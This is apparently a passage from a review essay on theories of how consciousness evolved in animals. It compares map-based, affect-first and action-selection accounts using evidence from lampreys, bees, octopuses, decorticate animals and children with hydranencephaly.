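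### The special features and three kinds of experience

By 2019, Feinberg and Mallatt were working from two premises. One was that an animal experiences images if its brain organises its senses into detailed, multisensory maps. The other was that an animal feels good or bad if it can learn new and complex behaviour from rewards and punishments. They judged that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods satisfy both, and then looked for other things that the nervous systems of these animals have in common. They call the results the special neurobiological features:

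- a brain with many neurons, perhaps more than 100,000, of many types
- elaborate sense organs, such as eyes and receptors for touch, taste and smell
- several levels of processing, with extensive two-way signalling and synchronised rhythms
- pathways that map the world and the body, or mark things as good or bad, and feed into areas that prepare movement
- mechanisms for selective attention and arousal
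- memory, whether brief or lasting

*Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (Feinberg and Mallatt, 2020) describes three stages of increasing complexity: life, nervous systems, and nervous systems with these features. In their view, consciousness emerges at the third stage through ordinary physical interactions among the parts. The list of features is a useful guide to what complex brains share, but it cannot confirm Feinberg and Mallatt's premises, because they used those premises to choose the animals.

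They divide experience into three overlapping kinds. Seeing the wasp and hearing it buzz are exteroceptive experiences, which represent the outside world. Fear of the wasp is an affective experience, which feels good or bad. A churning stomach is an interoceptive experience, which represents the inside of the body and is partly mapped and partly affective. They attribute mapped images in mammals mainly to the cortex and affective feelings mainly to structures below it, though other researchers place all experience in the cortex.

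This division limits what maps can explain. The circuits for affective feelings encode valence rather than space, so Feinberg and Mallatt need their premise about rewards and punishments to explain these feelings. In 2013 they rejected learning as a mark of consciousness, but by 2019 they had made complex learning one of their two criteria. They credited Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka with important additions to the argument.

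They also try to explain why seeing the wasp's yellow stripes is so unlike hearing its buzz. Light and sound have different physical properties and are processed in different neural pathways, so it would be surprising if they felt the same. In a later version of the theory, *Neurobiological emergentism*, Feinberg (2025) separates this question from the question of why experience is personal. He thinks experience is personal because it is a feature of one organism's living body. Both explanations are reasonable, but they do not explain why activity in the visual pathway produces an experience of yellow, or any experience at all.

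### From lampreys to bees

Feinberg and Mallatt use living animals to infer what the first vertebrate brains were like. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, split from the jawed vertebrates more than 460 million years ago, so features that both groups share were probably present in their common ancestor. Lampreys have eyes that form images, a forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain, a tectum with overlapping maps, and a well-developed reticular formation. Amphioxus, a small fish-shaped relative of the vertebrates, has no tectum, and its simple eye detects light and shadow but cannot form an image. The mapped senses therefore seem to have evolved after the ancestors of amphioxus branched off and before lampreys did. With the help of fossils, Feinberg and Mallatt date this to between 560 and 520 million years ago.

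Genetic evidence supports the same history. The gene *Hoxa2* helps to lay out the map of touch on the face in jawed vertebrates, and developmental studies link it to the same map in lampreys. Both groups therefore probably inherited the map instead of evolving it separately. This is good evidence of the map's age, but Feinberg and Mallatt still need their premise to infer experience from the map.

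In 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt assumed that invertebrates either were not conscious or had become so later. In *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* (2016), they allowed that some invertebrates might be conscious, and by 2019 they included cephalopods and all arthropods. Octopuses and squid have sharp senses, watch their surroundings closely and learn well. The case for arthropods is more controversial. Bees can learn and remember a complex visual pattern that marks food, and jumping spiders can follow a route to prey that they have seen only briefly from a distance. Feinberg and Mallatt infer that these animals form mapped images. They extend this to all arthropods because arthropod brains share a basic plan, but that does not guarantee that every mite or barnacle makes equally detailed maps.

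Mallatt and Feinberg also believe that the last common ancestor of vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods had no brain, and that consciousness therefore evolved independently in each group. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021), they accept that different brain structures can produce consciousness, but only within limits. Other theorists who start from the growing complexity of nervous systems apply much stricter criteria. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) places cephalopods and many vertebrates at a stage of "preconsciousness" and attributes what it calls the biological level of consciousness only to certain birds and mammals.

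### Maps without experience

A phone camera also records a scene point by point, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Feinberg and Mallatt reply that they mean a special kind of map, found in the brain, where levels signal to one another in both directions and new properties emerge as each level is added. In 2019 they wrote that brain maps were also more multisensory, unified and complex than anything in known computers. Neither reply permanently rules out conscious machines, because engineers can build two-way signalling into a machine and later computers could surpass those of 2019. Feinberg and Mallatt also hold that consciousness requires life. This would exclude machines however good their maps were, but the maps would then not be the reason for excluding them.

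Unconscious maps in the human brain are a more serious problem. The brain maps the positions of the limbs, but much of this information never enters experience. Signals from the inner ear adjust balance by reflex. Feinberg and Mallatt accept these cases and say they never claimed that every mapped pathway is conscious. They cite the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's suggestion that detailed information about the body's own movements would disturb the stable scene people need to act, which may be why such information stays unconscious. Still, if some mapped pathways in humans produce no experience, the same could be true of all the mapped pathways in a fish.

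Patients with blindsight add to the difficulty, because their counterpart of the tectum still receives signals from the eyes. Fish, which depend on the tectum, may have only this unconscious kind of vision. Feinberg and Mallatt reply that human vision, conscious and unconscious, depends so heavily on the cortex that it is a poor guide to animals whose vision never depended on one. They add that a fish with vision as bad as blindsight would quickly be eaten. Lampreys track prey, avoid danger and find spawning streams by smell. Some males wait beside a spawning pair until the right moment, then wrap themselves around the pair to fertilise the eggs.

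That is far beyond what blindsight patients do with their blind field, so lamprey perception cannot be much like blindsight. It could still be unconscious, and Feinberg and Mallatt admit that fish might have much better unconscious abilities than people. They propose recording from the tectum and thalamus of frogs and young zebrafish to look for synchronised activity and for signals returning from higher to lower levels. Many researchers associate such activity with conscious perception in mammals. If it were missing in fish, the case for tectal consciousness would be much weaker. If it were present, the tectum would resemble the cortex in one more respect, but a sceptic could still ask whether the activity is enough for experience without a cortex.

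### A model for choosing actions

Maps might matter only when an animal uses them to predict what will happen and decide what to do, a view Safron (2022) takes in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*. He describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory signals, correcting itself when it is wrong, and choosing actions that should bring about the states it prefers. He proposes that experience is what this modelling is like when the model is coherent in space, time and cause.

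Suppose a dog watches a ball roll behind a sofa. The ball disappears from the map on the dog's retina, but the dog can keep track of it using its model of the room. In that model, the ball is still somewhere in relation to the sofa (space), it is still moving (time), and it should come out at the other end because it was rolling that way (cause). The dog can run round and wait for it, but to do so it also has to allow for how its own running changes what it sees.

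Safron combines global workspace theory with integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. He thinks consciousness requires both integrating information and making it widely available, but that neither is enough. A large network of simple, densely connected units might integrate a lot of information without representing anything. Safron thinks that to be conscious, it would also need to model a world and control an embodied agent in it.

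The requirement of coherence comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued that a mind must already have the concepts of space, time and cause before it can make judgements. Hermann von Helmholtz replied that people build these concepts through a sense of self and of acting freely. For example, someone who turns her head can discover which changes in the scene depend on her. Safron thinks both were partly right, and suggests that evolution supplies some initial structure and experience then develops it.

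This handles the phone camera example better than complexity does, since the phone does not use its picture to pursue goals of its own. It may also explain why some maps are unconscious. The hippocampus represents places and routes, but Safron doubts that people experience these representations directly, because the representations lack the necessary grounding in the senses. He thinks people experience a visual scene through the precuneus, a region of cortex near the back of the brain. Researchers would need to identify structures with a similar role in fish or bees before they could use the theory to date the origin of consciousness.

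Feinberg and Mallatt give mapped experience much the same function, saying that it provides a unified simulation of the body moving through its surroundings and lets an animal predict the results of its actions a moment ahead. Selection would favour such a model, but it is less clear why the animal must experience it, because a robot that maps a room and plans a route round the furniture also represents space, time and cause in a simple way. Safron leaves open how much coherence a system needs to be conscious, and in which respects, so his theory does not yet distinguish such a robot from a dog.

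### Whether open-ended learning leaves out space

Several critics think UAL gives too small a role to the representation of space, and Birch and colleagues discuss three of them. Elizabeth Irvine proposed a further transition marker, an animal's ability to represent itself acting in space, with goals that guide its choice of action. David Rudrauf and Kenneth Williford wanted the hallmarks of consciousness to include three-dimensional projective geometry, the kind of processing that gives a scene its perspective. Godfrey-Smith's argument about animals that move quickly is similar but does not rely on vision.

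Birch and colleagues reply that the emphasis on three-dimensional geometry is "vision-centric". An animal might smell and feel things consciously without representing itself in extended space, and researchers can look for UAL as a marker even in animals with poor distance vision. They think the distinction between self and other is what matters in having a point of view, and their list already includes it.

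The reply works against treating perspective as a requirement for all consciousness, but less well against maps in general. Feinberg and Mallatt describe the hagfish, a burrowing relative of the lamprey that has poor vision but very sensitive smell and touch. They imagine that it experiences a three-dimensional world of smells, touches and tastes, with almost no sight. Irvine's proposal also need not exclude animals that lack spatial models, because she offered such models as an additional marker, and an animal without them could still qualify through UAL.

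In a 2021 commentary, Mallatt supported the theory, including its choice of animals and its Cambrian date, but he wanted its proponents to say which animals are not conscious. He proposed that an animal without integrated maps of the world and its own body is not a serious candidate for consciousness. Birch and colleagues agree that map-like representations are extremely important in the architecture behind UAL, but they keep UAL as a positive marker only, partly because they hope a theory that rules no animal out will win wider agreement.

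Unlike UAL, Mallatt's rule would give an earliest date for the origin of consciousness, because it implies that nothing was conscious before the first integrated maps. But the rule assumes that experience requires maps, and the evidence from lampreys and bees does not test that assumption, because both animals have maps. A simple animal with no maps might still have a vague feeling of comfort or distress.

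Both theories pick out the same three groups of animals and the same period, so the broad distribution of maps and learning does not favour either. They would differ over a species with rich, multisensory maps but only limited associative learning. Feinberg and Mallatt would expect it to experience images, while Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka would leave open whether it does.

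## Felt bodily need as the first form of consciousness

Several theorists think consciousness began with feelings such as comfort and distress rather than with maps of the world. They think thirst, pain and breathlessness were the first experiences, and that conscious sight and hearing came later.

The physiologist Derek Denton called hunger, thirst, pain and similar sensations "primordial emotions", which take over a person's attention and compel an intention to act. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that feelings register changes in the chances of survival and reproduction, pleasant ones when the chances improve and unpleasant ones when they worsen. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced feelings to circuits below the cortex that also drive instincts such as rage, attachment and play.

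The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who built on all this work, argues in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019) that researchers made consciousness look more mysterious than it is by studying vision. People can see things without being aware of them, so explaining how vision works does not explain why seeing comes with experience. Solms thinks feelings are different because they cannot occur without being felt.

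### Water, salt and a lion

Suppose an antelope is short of both water and salt. There is a waterhole in one direction and a salt lick in the other, and a lion is resting near the water. The antelope's kidneys can slow its loss of both without the antelope feeling it, just as people do not feel the adjustments that keep their blood pressure steady. But the kidneys cannot replace what the antelope has already lost, so it has to go to the waterhole or the salt lick.

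Suppose an animal's need for water is 6 out of 10 and its need for salt is 4. The animal could not use the total, 10 out of 20, to choose between water and a salt lick, because the total would be the same if the figures were reversed and the salt lick were the better choice. The two needs also affect each other, since drinking dilutes the salt in the blood and eating salt makes the animal thirstier. *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021) gives the example of an animal with 5/10 of fear and 9/10 of sleepiness. Treating these as 14/20 of a single need might make it fall asleep in front of a predator.

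The right ranking of needs depends on how large each one is and on what the surroundings offer, so a fixed order of priority would not work either. Fear of the lion should usually come before thirst, but an antelope close to death from dehydration should take the risk. Since the antelope cannot walk in two directions at once, it has to act on one need at a time. Following a model by the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, Solms places this selection mainly in the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain where he says signals about all the body's needs converge.

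This explains why an animal must rank its needs, but not why it should feel anything. Solms accepts that evolution could supply automatic rules for predictable situations, so he bases his case for feeling on unpredictable ones. Someone trapped in a burning building has no rule for which way to run. She tries a corridor and judges whether to go on by whether the feeling of suffocation grows or fades as the air changes. Solms thinks people feel only the need that currently has priority. A man running for his life, for example, may wet himself without giving it a thought. He also thinks thirst must feel different from fear, because the brain has to keep the two needs apart to rank them in each new situation.

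The burning building illustrates well why a signal of need has to be available while an animal is choosing. It is less clear that the signal has to be an experience. A robot could steer by a carbon dioxide sensor and store its temperature and battery level as separate quantities. Solms concedes that some unconscious mechanism might have done the same job, just as animals can move without legs. He claims only that feeling is how vertebrates do it, which is the weaker of the two claims Robinson and colleagues distinguished.

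### Expected uncertainty and precision

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, put the theory into mathematical form. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that living things survive by predicting the signals they receive and keeping their prediction errors small. The conditions an animal needs count as predictions in this scheme. A human body, for example, "predicts" a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5°C, so a fever produces an error.

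Each error has a precision, which measures how reliable the signal is (technically, the inverse of its variance). Precision acts as a weight, so an error e with precision ω affects what the animal does in proportion to ω × e. The invented figures below illustrate how this weighting could change the antelope's priorities.

| | Water | Salt |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2 | 3 |
| Precision on the open plain | 1 | 1 |
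| Weighted error on the open plain | 2 | 3 |
| Precision near the waterhole | 4 | 0.5 |
| Weighted error near the waterhole | 8 | 1.5 |

On the plain, the antelope looks for salt. Near the waterhole, it goes to drink, although neither shortage has changed.

Solms and Friston connect feeling with changes in precision. In their simplified model, the expected uncertainty about a need is −½ log ω, so it falls as the precision ω rises. If the smell of water raises the precision from 1 to 4, expected uncertainty falls by about 0.69, and the antelope should feel better before it drinks. If the wind changes and the precision drops back to 1, the antelope should feel worse. They identify the setting of precision in the brain with arousal, in which cells in the upper brainstem adjust how strongly other cells respond to error signals.

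"Uncertainty" has an unusual meaning here. An antelope shut in a dry pen might be certain that no water was coming, and it would presumably feel terrible. Solms and Friston can say that the lack of water still counts as surprising, because the animal's body keeps "predicting" enough water whatever the animal has learned. That explains the example, but it makes felt uncertainty more like being in danger than like not knowing something.

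The simplified equations also imply that a very thirsty animal would respond less to its thirst than a slightly thirsty one. Precision (ω) changes at a rate of ½(1/ω − e²), where e is the error, so it settles when ω equals 1/e². A steady error of 2 gives a precision of 0.25 and a weighted error of 0.5, while a steady error of 4 gives a precision of 0.0625 and a weighted error of only 0.25. Solms avoids this result by proposing that signals about vital needs take priority, since experience cannot revise the targets an animal inherits. The proposal makes biological sense, but it accounts for much of how needs are ranked and does not follow from the equations.

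Solms and Friston do not claim that everything the equations describe has feelings, and they call the simplest cases "proto-mental". Solms does think engineers could in principle build a conscious system along these lines.

### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac thought that animals compare unlike things on a single scale, pleasure. In *Physiological Role of Pleasure* (1971), he pointed out that warm water on the hand is pleasant when someone is chilled and unpleasant when they are overheated, so the pleasure depends on what the body needs. In *Pleasure: The Common Currency* (1992), he argued that people and animals settle conflicts between motives by choosing whatever they expect to bring the most pleasure overall. In one of his experiments, rats left a warm nest with ordinary food and crossed a freezing run to get something tastier.

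This seems to contradict Solms, who says needs have no common denominator. Most of the conflict disappears if the scale applies to actions and not to needs. Suppose relief from thirst adds 6 to an action's score for the antelope, and danger from the lion subtracts 8. Drinking now scores −2 and waiting scores 0, so the antelope waits. When the lion leaves, drinking scores 6. The antelope can keep thirst and fear separate and still compare its possible actions. Feelings seem to be like this too, since thirst and fear are quite different but both are unpleasant.

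Any sufficiently consistent set of choices can be described as if the chooser were maximising a single quantity. Economists describe firms' decisions this way without supposing that a firm enjoys its profits. Consistent choices in rats are therefore evidence of something that works like a common scale, but not evidence that the scale consists of pleasure.

The philosopher Walter Veit uses the common currency to explain when consciousness evolved. *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (Veit, 2023) starts from life-history theory, the study of how organisms divide limited time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. A fish guarding its eggs has less time to feed. Veit calls the difficulty of making such trade-offs well "pathological complexity". He argues that it increased sharply in the Cambrian, when animals with more complex bodies and senses had many more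 actions to choose between. He thinks feeling good or bad evolved as an efficient way to compare these actions.

Veit's account gives affect-first theories a selective pressure for consciousness and a date for its origin. But plants also divide resources between growth, defence and seeds, and few biologists think plants need feelings to do this. The argument therefore depends on unconscious methods of comparison being inadequate for fast, flexible behaviour.

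### Pain as an alarm

Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, propose a simpler function for the first feelings. They call the oldest form of consciousness "basic arousal", a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic feelings without focused attention. An animal normally adjusts to its surroundings gradually, for example by sweating more as the day warms up. If it suddenly enters a dangerously hot place, gradual adjustment is too slow, and an alarm has to override everything else and make it flee.

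Newen and Montemayor accept that fleeing does not require experience, any more than pulling a hand off a hot stove does. They argue that pain also makes the person keep her hand away from the stove, rest it while it heals, and learn to avoid anything else that hurts, even after one encounter. In their account, attention-guided consciousness, or "general alertness", came later and made more advanced learning possible. Reflection on one's own mind and the minds of others is a special form of general alertness.

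They note that people who cannot feel pain tend to die young. But in the condition they cite, the nerve fibres that detect injury fail to develop, so these people lack the signal as well as the feeling. Some of the benefits they list may not require pain, since the rats with severed spinal cords that Birch described also learned to avoid harm.

Newen and Montemayor also disagree with Solms about choice. Solms thinks feeling evolved because it lets an animal choose in situations for which it has no rule. Newen and Montemayor think basic arousal sets off fairly rigid programmes, and choice begins with general alertness. If they are right, the first feelings evolved to interrupt whatever an animal was doing, and the ability to weigh its need for water against its need for salt came later.

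### Feeling without a cortex

The case that feelings came first rests mostly on evidence that they do not need the cortex. Some of it comes from children with hydranencephaly, whose cerebral hemispheres are largely missing. Doctors have often assumed that these children are awake but not conscious. Alan Shewmon and colleagues studied four of them in 1999 and concluded that all were conscious by the ordinary criteria of a neurological examination. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, notes that nobody had previously documented the abilities of such children at home.

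*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) drew on a much larger but less systematic set of observations. Solms reports that Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their emails and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video. The children smiled and laughed when familiar adults played with them, cried and arched their backs when upset, and preferred certain toys and tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on favourite toys. *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) later reported a more formal survey of carers.

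These children are clearly responsive, and their emotions suit the situation. But most of the observations come from people who love them and from a researcher who selected the most informative messages. The children also have more than a brainstem. According to the case report *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy*, the thalamus and basal ganglia are typically intact, and part of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, may survive.

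Researchers can better control which brain tissue is missing in animals. Solms describes rats that lost their cortex soon after birth but could still groom, play, swim, defend themselves and mate. He also describes females without a cortex that raised their pups to maturity. Newen and Montemayor cite experiments in which cats without a cortex learned to tell visual patterns apart in a maze.

Critics accept the reported behaviour but reject the conclusion drawn from it. Coenen (2007) replied to Merker that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but that experience seems to need the thalamus and cortex working together. Morin (2007), in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, added that nothing these children or rats do seems to require reflection on themselves. Morin's point does little to weaken the affect-first view, which does not claim that the first conscious animals reflected on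 anything.

Coenen's objection is more serious. Solms answers that the children are not blankly awake, because they show pleasure and distress at appropriate times. Yet some people with brain damage laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad, so the brain can produce the expression of an emotion without the emotion. Their outbursts often do not fit the situation, but the children's reactions usually do. The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests checking whether the children's sleep has phases like REM and non-REM sleep. This would provide little evidence, because the brainstem generates REM sleep and might do so whether or not the child was dreaming.

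Solms cites evidence from adults, who can say what they feel. In one case report, electrical stimulation of the substantia nigra, a structure in the midbrain, brought on severe depression in a patient during surgery. In brain scans from the year 2000, people reliving fear, sadness, anger or joy showed strong activity in the upper brainstem and reduced activity in the cortex. Damage to as little as two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem can cause a coma.

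All these people had a cortex until then, so the feeling may have depended on it. Damage to one part of the brain can end a feeling that arises in another. Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown, for example, hold that an emotion becomes conscious only when the cortex represents it in the right way. Solms replies that people who have lost the cortical areas most often proposed as the seat of feeling still have feelings, sometimes stronger ones. In *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, Solms and Panksepp (2012) describe a man whose insula, one of these areas, had been destroyed on both sides. When an interviewer asked the man what he would say if told that he wasn't there, he replied that the interviewer must have gone blind and deaf. Solms and Panksepp acknowledge that his case counts only against theories that single out the insula, because he still had the rest of his cortex.

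Newen and Montemayor rely partly on an experiment with anaesthetised macaques. Stimulating one part of the thalamus woke the monkeys, and they lost consciousness again when the stimulation stopped. During stimulation they reacted to touch and pain but, in Newen and Montemayor's account, could not do tasks that needed focused attention. This is evidence for a simple waking state, but hardly for feeling without a cortex, because the monkeys' cortex was intact and the experimenters concluded that the thalamus had its effect by controlling the cortex.

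### Bees, octopuses and unfelt values

Bees and octopuses have no cortex, so experimenters look for behaviour that would be hard to explain as a reflex. Gibbons and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bees choose between feeders marked with different colours. Some held a 40 per cent sugar solution and were heated to 55°C, a harmful temperature. The others were unheated and held between 10 and 40 per cent sugar. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones were just as sweet, but went to the hot ones more often as the unheated ones became less sweet. They used learned colours to make these choices, so the trade-off took place in the brain and was not just a weaker reaction in the feet.

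In *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, Crook (2021) tested whether an injury changes how octopuses feel about a place. She injected dilute acid into one arm and put each animal in the chamber it had originally preferred. The octopuses then avoided that chamber, while animals injected with salt water did not. Octopuses injected with acid also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, but uninjured octopuses did not. All the animals injected with acid groomed the wound, and the anaesthetic stopped this.

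The octopus experiment is the more persuasive of the two, because the animals valued relief only if they had something to be relieved of. Both experiments make it very likely that these animals treat harm as bad and can weigh or remember it. Neither settles whether they feel that badness, since much simpler animals also make trade-offs. Ghosh and colleagues (2016) let roundworms, which have only 302 neurons, cross a harmful barrier to reach an attractive smell. Hungry worms crossed more readily than well-fed ones.

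People can also be influenced by values they do not feel. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) showed people smiling or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, and then offered them a drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after the smiling faces, but reported no change in how they felt. An affect-first theorist can reply that these people still felt thirsty, and that the faces only influenced a choice that already mattered to them because of their thirst. Solms also separates needs, which can be unconscious, from feelings, which cannot. The reply is fair, but it weakens his original argument, because if values can guide behaviour without being felt, he cannot show that bees or worms have feelings by pointing to their needs and choices.

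### Whether feeling already requires open-ended learning

Jablonka and Ginsburg agree that conscious animals act to satisfy felt needs, but they do not think such feelings could have come before the rest of consciousness. To rank water, salt and the lion flexibly, the antelope has to recognise each, remember what they have led to before, and compare them given its own condition. They think this requires the whole architecture that evolved through selection for unlimited associative learning.

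Jablonka and Ginsburg give two examples of feelings that differ from the current state of the body. Denton pointed out that a thirsty animal feels relief many minutes before drinking has restored the balance of salt in its blood, so an antelope can leave a dangerous waterhole early. An injured animal may feel no pain while fear is driving its escape. They conclude that the feeling depends on a mental representation of the body, which can differ for a while from the body's actual condition. However, thirst could fade early simply because receptors in the mouth and throat register the drinking and switch off the urge to drink before the water reaches the blood.

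The evidence from children with hydranencephaly fits both views. Solms thinks an upper brainstem is enough for their feelings, while Jablonka and Ginsburg can say that enough of the architecture for unlimited associative learning survives, since they do not tie that architecture to the cortex. A more useful case would be an animal that could rank its needs sensibly in situations new to it and its ancestors, but could not learn about new combinations of stimuli. Solms would have reason to call it conscious, whereas Jablonka and Ginsburg would doubt that it could rank its needs so flexibly without the rest of the architecture for unlimited associative learning. The roundworm is not a clear example, because its ancestors probably often had to balance hunger against a harmful barrier, and inherited rules could be enough to solve that problem.

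## Choosing and controlling action as the function of consciousness

In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), Merker argues that consciousness evolved because it helped mobile animals with centralised brains decide what to do. An antelope that puts thirst first, for example, still has to choose a waterhole and a way of getting there, and everything it sees shifts as soon as it moves. Merker infers this function from the fact that people experience a stable world in which to act, but not the calculations that keep it stable while their eyes, head and limbs move, or the thousands of muscle movements involved in reaching a goal. Open-ended learning plays no part in his explanation.

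### Self-caused and world-caused change

When someone's eyes turn to the right, everything in view shifts to the left. The same shift would occur if the eyes stayed still and the world moved left. In 1950 the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain keeps a copy of each command to the muscles, which they called an efference copy, and uses it to cancel the sensory change that the movement should cause.

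Suppose someone is looking at a cup on a table. The brain can estimate how far the cup has moved by adding the commanded turn of the eye to the shift of the cup's image, with movements to the right counted as positive.

| What happens | Commanded turn | Shift of image | Estimated movement of cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eye turns and the cup stays still | 10° | −10° | 0° |
| The eye turns and the cup slides 3° right | 10° | −7° | 3° |
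| A finger pushes the eye 2° right and the cup stays still | 0° | −2° | −2° |

Franklin (2005), in *Why subjective consciousness?*, suggests trying the last case by closing one eye and pressing gently on the lid of the other. Whatever one is looking at seems to move, because the finger turns the eye without a command from the brain, so there is no copy of a command to cancel the shift.

*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) describes the experiment behind the proposal. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down and held it there with wax. In the light the fly walked in circles, but in the dark it moved normally. Because its head was upside down, a 10° turn to the right made the scene appear to shift right instead of left. Adding the efference copy gave 20° instead of zero, as if the surroundings had swung to the right. The fly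 turned to follow them, which made the error worse.

However, cancelling the effects of one's own movements cannot be enough for consciousness. An earthworm recoils from a touch but not from the ground it crawls over, and Merker attributes this to fibres in its nerve cord. Even sponges, which have no nervous system, can monitor the flow of water they produce.

Merker thinks consciousness became useful when animals had several sense organs on body parts that move separately. Once the eyes can turn in the head, a point on the retina no longer corresponds to a fixed direction relative to the ears. An animal that hears a rustle and sees a movement must account for where its eyes are pointing before it can tell whether both came from the same bush.

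Vallortigara objects that this still does not explain why an animal should feel anything. He suggests that a sensation began as a bodily reaction to a stimulus, with an efference copy of its own. When a moving object hits a still finger, nothing cancels this copy, and the person feels the touch. When the finger moves to meet the object, the copy of that movement cancels the copy of the reaction, and the person perceives the object with little sensation. This fits light touch fairly well, but someone who steps on a tack feels a lot of pain even though her own movement brought her foot down on it.

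### Targets, actions and motives

In 2007 Merker developed the theory further, arguing that a brain can choose more efficiently if it considers targets, actions and motives together, because they depend on one another. Merker calls this dependence the "selection triangle". Suppose the lion charges and the antelope runs towards a thicket with two gaps in it. The left gap is nearer, but the antelope is already veering right at full speed and might fall if it swerved left. With no lion behind it, it would ignore both gaps and go to drink. The best target therefore depends on what the body is doing and on which need is most urgent.

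This is difficult because the information comes in different forms. The eyes supply patterns of light, the joints supply angles, and thirst has no location in the antelope's surroundings. Merker proposes that the brain combines this information in a simulation, a model of the body inside a stable model of the world. Both models use the same spatial coordinates, and motives bias the choice between targets. In his view, a brain that works this way is conscious.

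He places the basic version in the roof of the midbrain, in and around the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum. The colliculus uses its stacked sensory maps to locate possible targets. The basal ganglia, which help select actions, send signals to its middle layers through the substantia nigra. Signals about motives come from the hypothalamus, which regulates drives such as hunger and sex, and from the periaqueductal grey.

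The simulation also has a viewpoint. People seem to look out from a single point behind the bridge of the nose, through an opening where the upper face should be. Merker notes that a real view from there would show the inside of the skull, so he takes the opening as a sign that the body people experience is a model. Merker (2013) later made this first-person perspective the central thing a theory of consciousness has to explain. His simulation explains why experience has a point of view. However, a driving game also calculates a stable world from the driver's position, and hardly anyone thinks the game is conscious.

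Merker's case for the midbrain rests partly on anatomy. No nerve that controls muscles starts above the midbrain, so the forebrain can affect behaviour only through a narrow stretch of brainstem. Merker thinks the brain's many parallel processes have to be reduced to one course of action there. But commands to the legs also pass through the spinal cord, and few people would infer from this that the spinal cord is conscious.

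He also cites operations in which the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper removed large pieces of cortex from people with epilepsy under local anaesthetic. The patients stayed conscious and kept talking during the removal. This is good evidence that consciousness does not depend on any one removed area, but each patient still had a lot of cortex left.

Experiments on cats provide more direct evidence of what the midbrain does. In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague removed the visual areas of the cortex on one side of the brain, after which the cats ignored everything on the opposite side of space. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, they began turning towards objects on the ignored side again. The first operation had upset the balance between the two colliculi and the second partly restored it, so some of the apparent blindness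 had come from the midbrain. But the cats still could not tell patterns apart on that side, so their regained vision may have been as unconscious as blindsight.

### From the midbrain to the bee

In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein extended Merker's theory to insects. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), by Birch, sets out their argument. Barron and Klein compare the superior colliculus to the central complex, which lies between the mushroom bodies in the insect brain. Both structures combine several senses to model the moving animal in its surroundings, and both send signals to the systems that control movement. They reason that if the midbrain is enough for consciousness in vertebrates, the central complex and its associated structures should be enough in insects.

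Some critics reject the claim about vertebrates. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) argues that people need the cortex for experience, and cites the effects of removing the superior colliculus as evidence against Merker. In 2007 Merker predicted that losing the colliculus would make an animal worse at choosing targets but would not stop it choosing them, because other parts of the brain can also select targets. Macaques without a colliculus can indeed still move their eyes to a target, though they make a narrower range of eye movements and are hard to distract.

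Merker's prediction is consistent with the monkeys' behaviour, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the monkeys are still conscious, the colliculus is not essential for consciousness. If they are not, an animal can look at and choose things quite well without being conscious.

Merker's description of insects also poses a problem for Barron and Klein. He considers their nervous systems decentralised, with much of the control in clusters of nerve cells along the body. An ant can survive without its brain and will still perform many complex actions if something stimulates its body. But these actions are unrelated to anything at a distance, which suggests that an intact ant uses its brain to find its way around.

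In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) admit that their earlier work generalised Merker's claims loosely. They now rely less on structural similarities between the two kinds of brain and more on a calculation both might perform, an estimate of how each possible action would affect each of the animal's needs.

Suppose a bee can visit clover for 10 units of nectar, poppies for 10 units of pollen, or a mixed patch for 4 units of each. If the hive badly needs both, the mixed patch may be best, but no fixed weighting of nectar and pollen would send the bee there. With a weight of one half for each, the clover and the poppies score 5 and the mixed patch scores 4. Changing the weights makes either the clover or the poppies score higher. The bee could instead keep the two amounts separate and judge each trip by the smaller one. The clover and the poppies would then score 0, and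 the mixed patch 4.

Klein and Barron call the system that produces these separate estimates a phenomenal interface. In insects, it consists mainly of the central complex and the mushroom bodies. The central complex uses efference copies to account for the insect's own turns and can keep track of a heading even when the insect loses sight of its landmark. The mushroom bodies add the learned value of things, which also depends on the insect's current state. Fruit flies, for example, learn about food only when hungry. The insect can therefore represent its surroundings from its own position, with some things attractive and others repellent.

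Klein and Barron place consciousness slightly earlier in the process of choosing an action than Merker does. Merker identifies it with a simulation in which the brain makes its choice, whereas Klein and Barron think the interface only supplies the estimates and the brain chooses afterwards.

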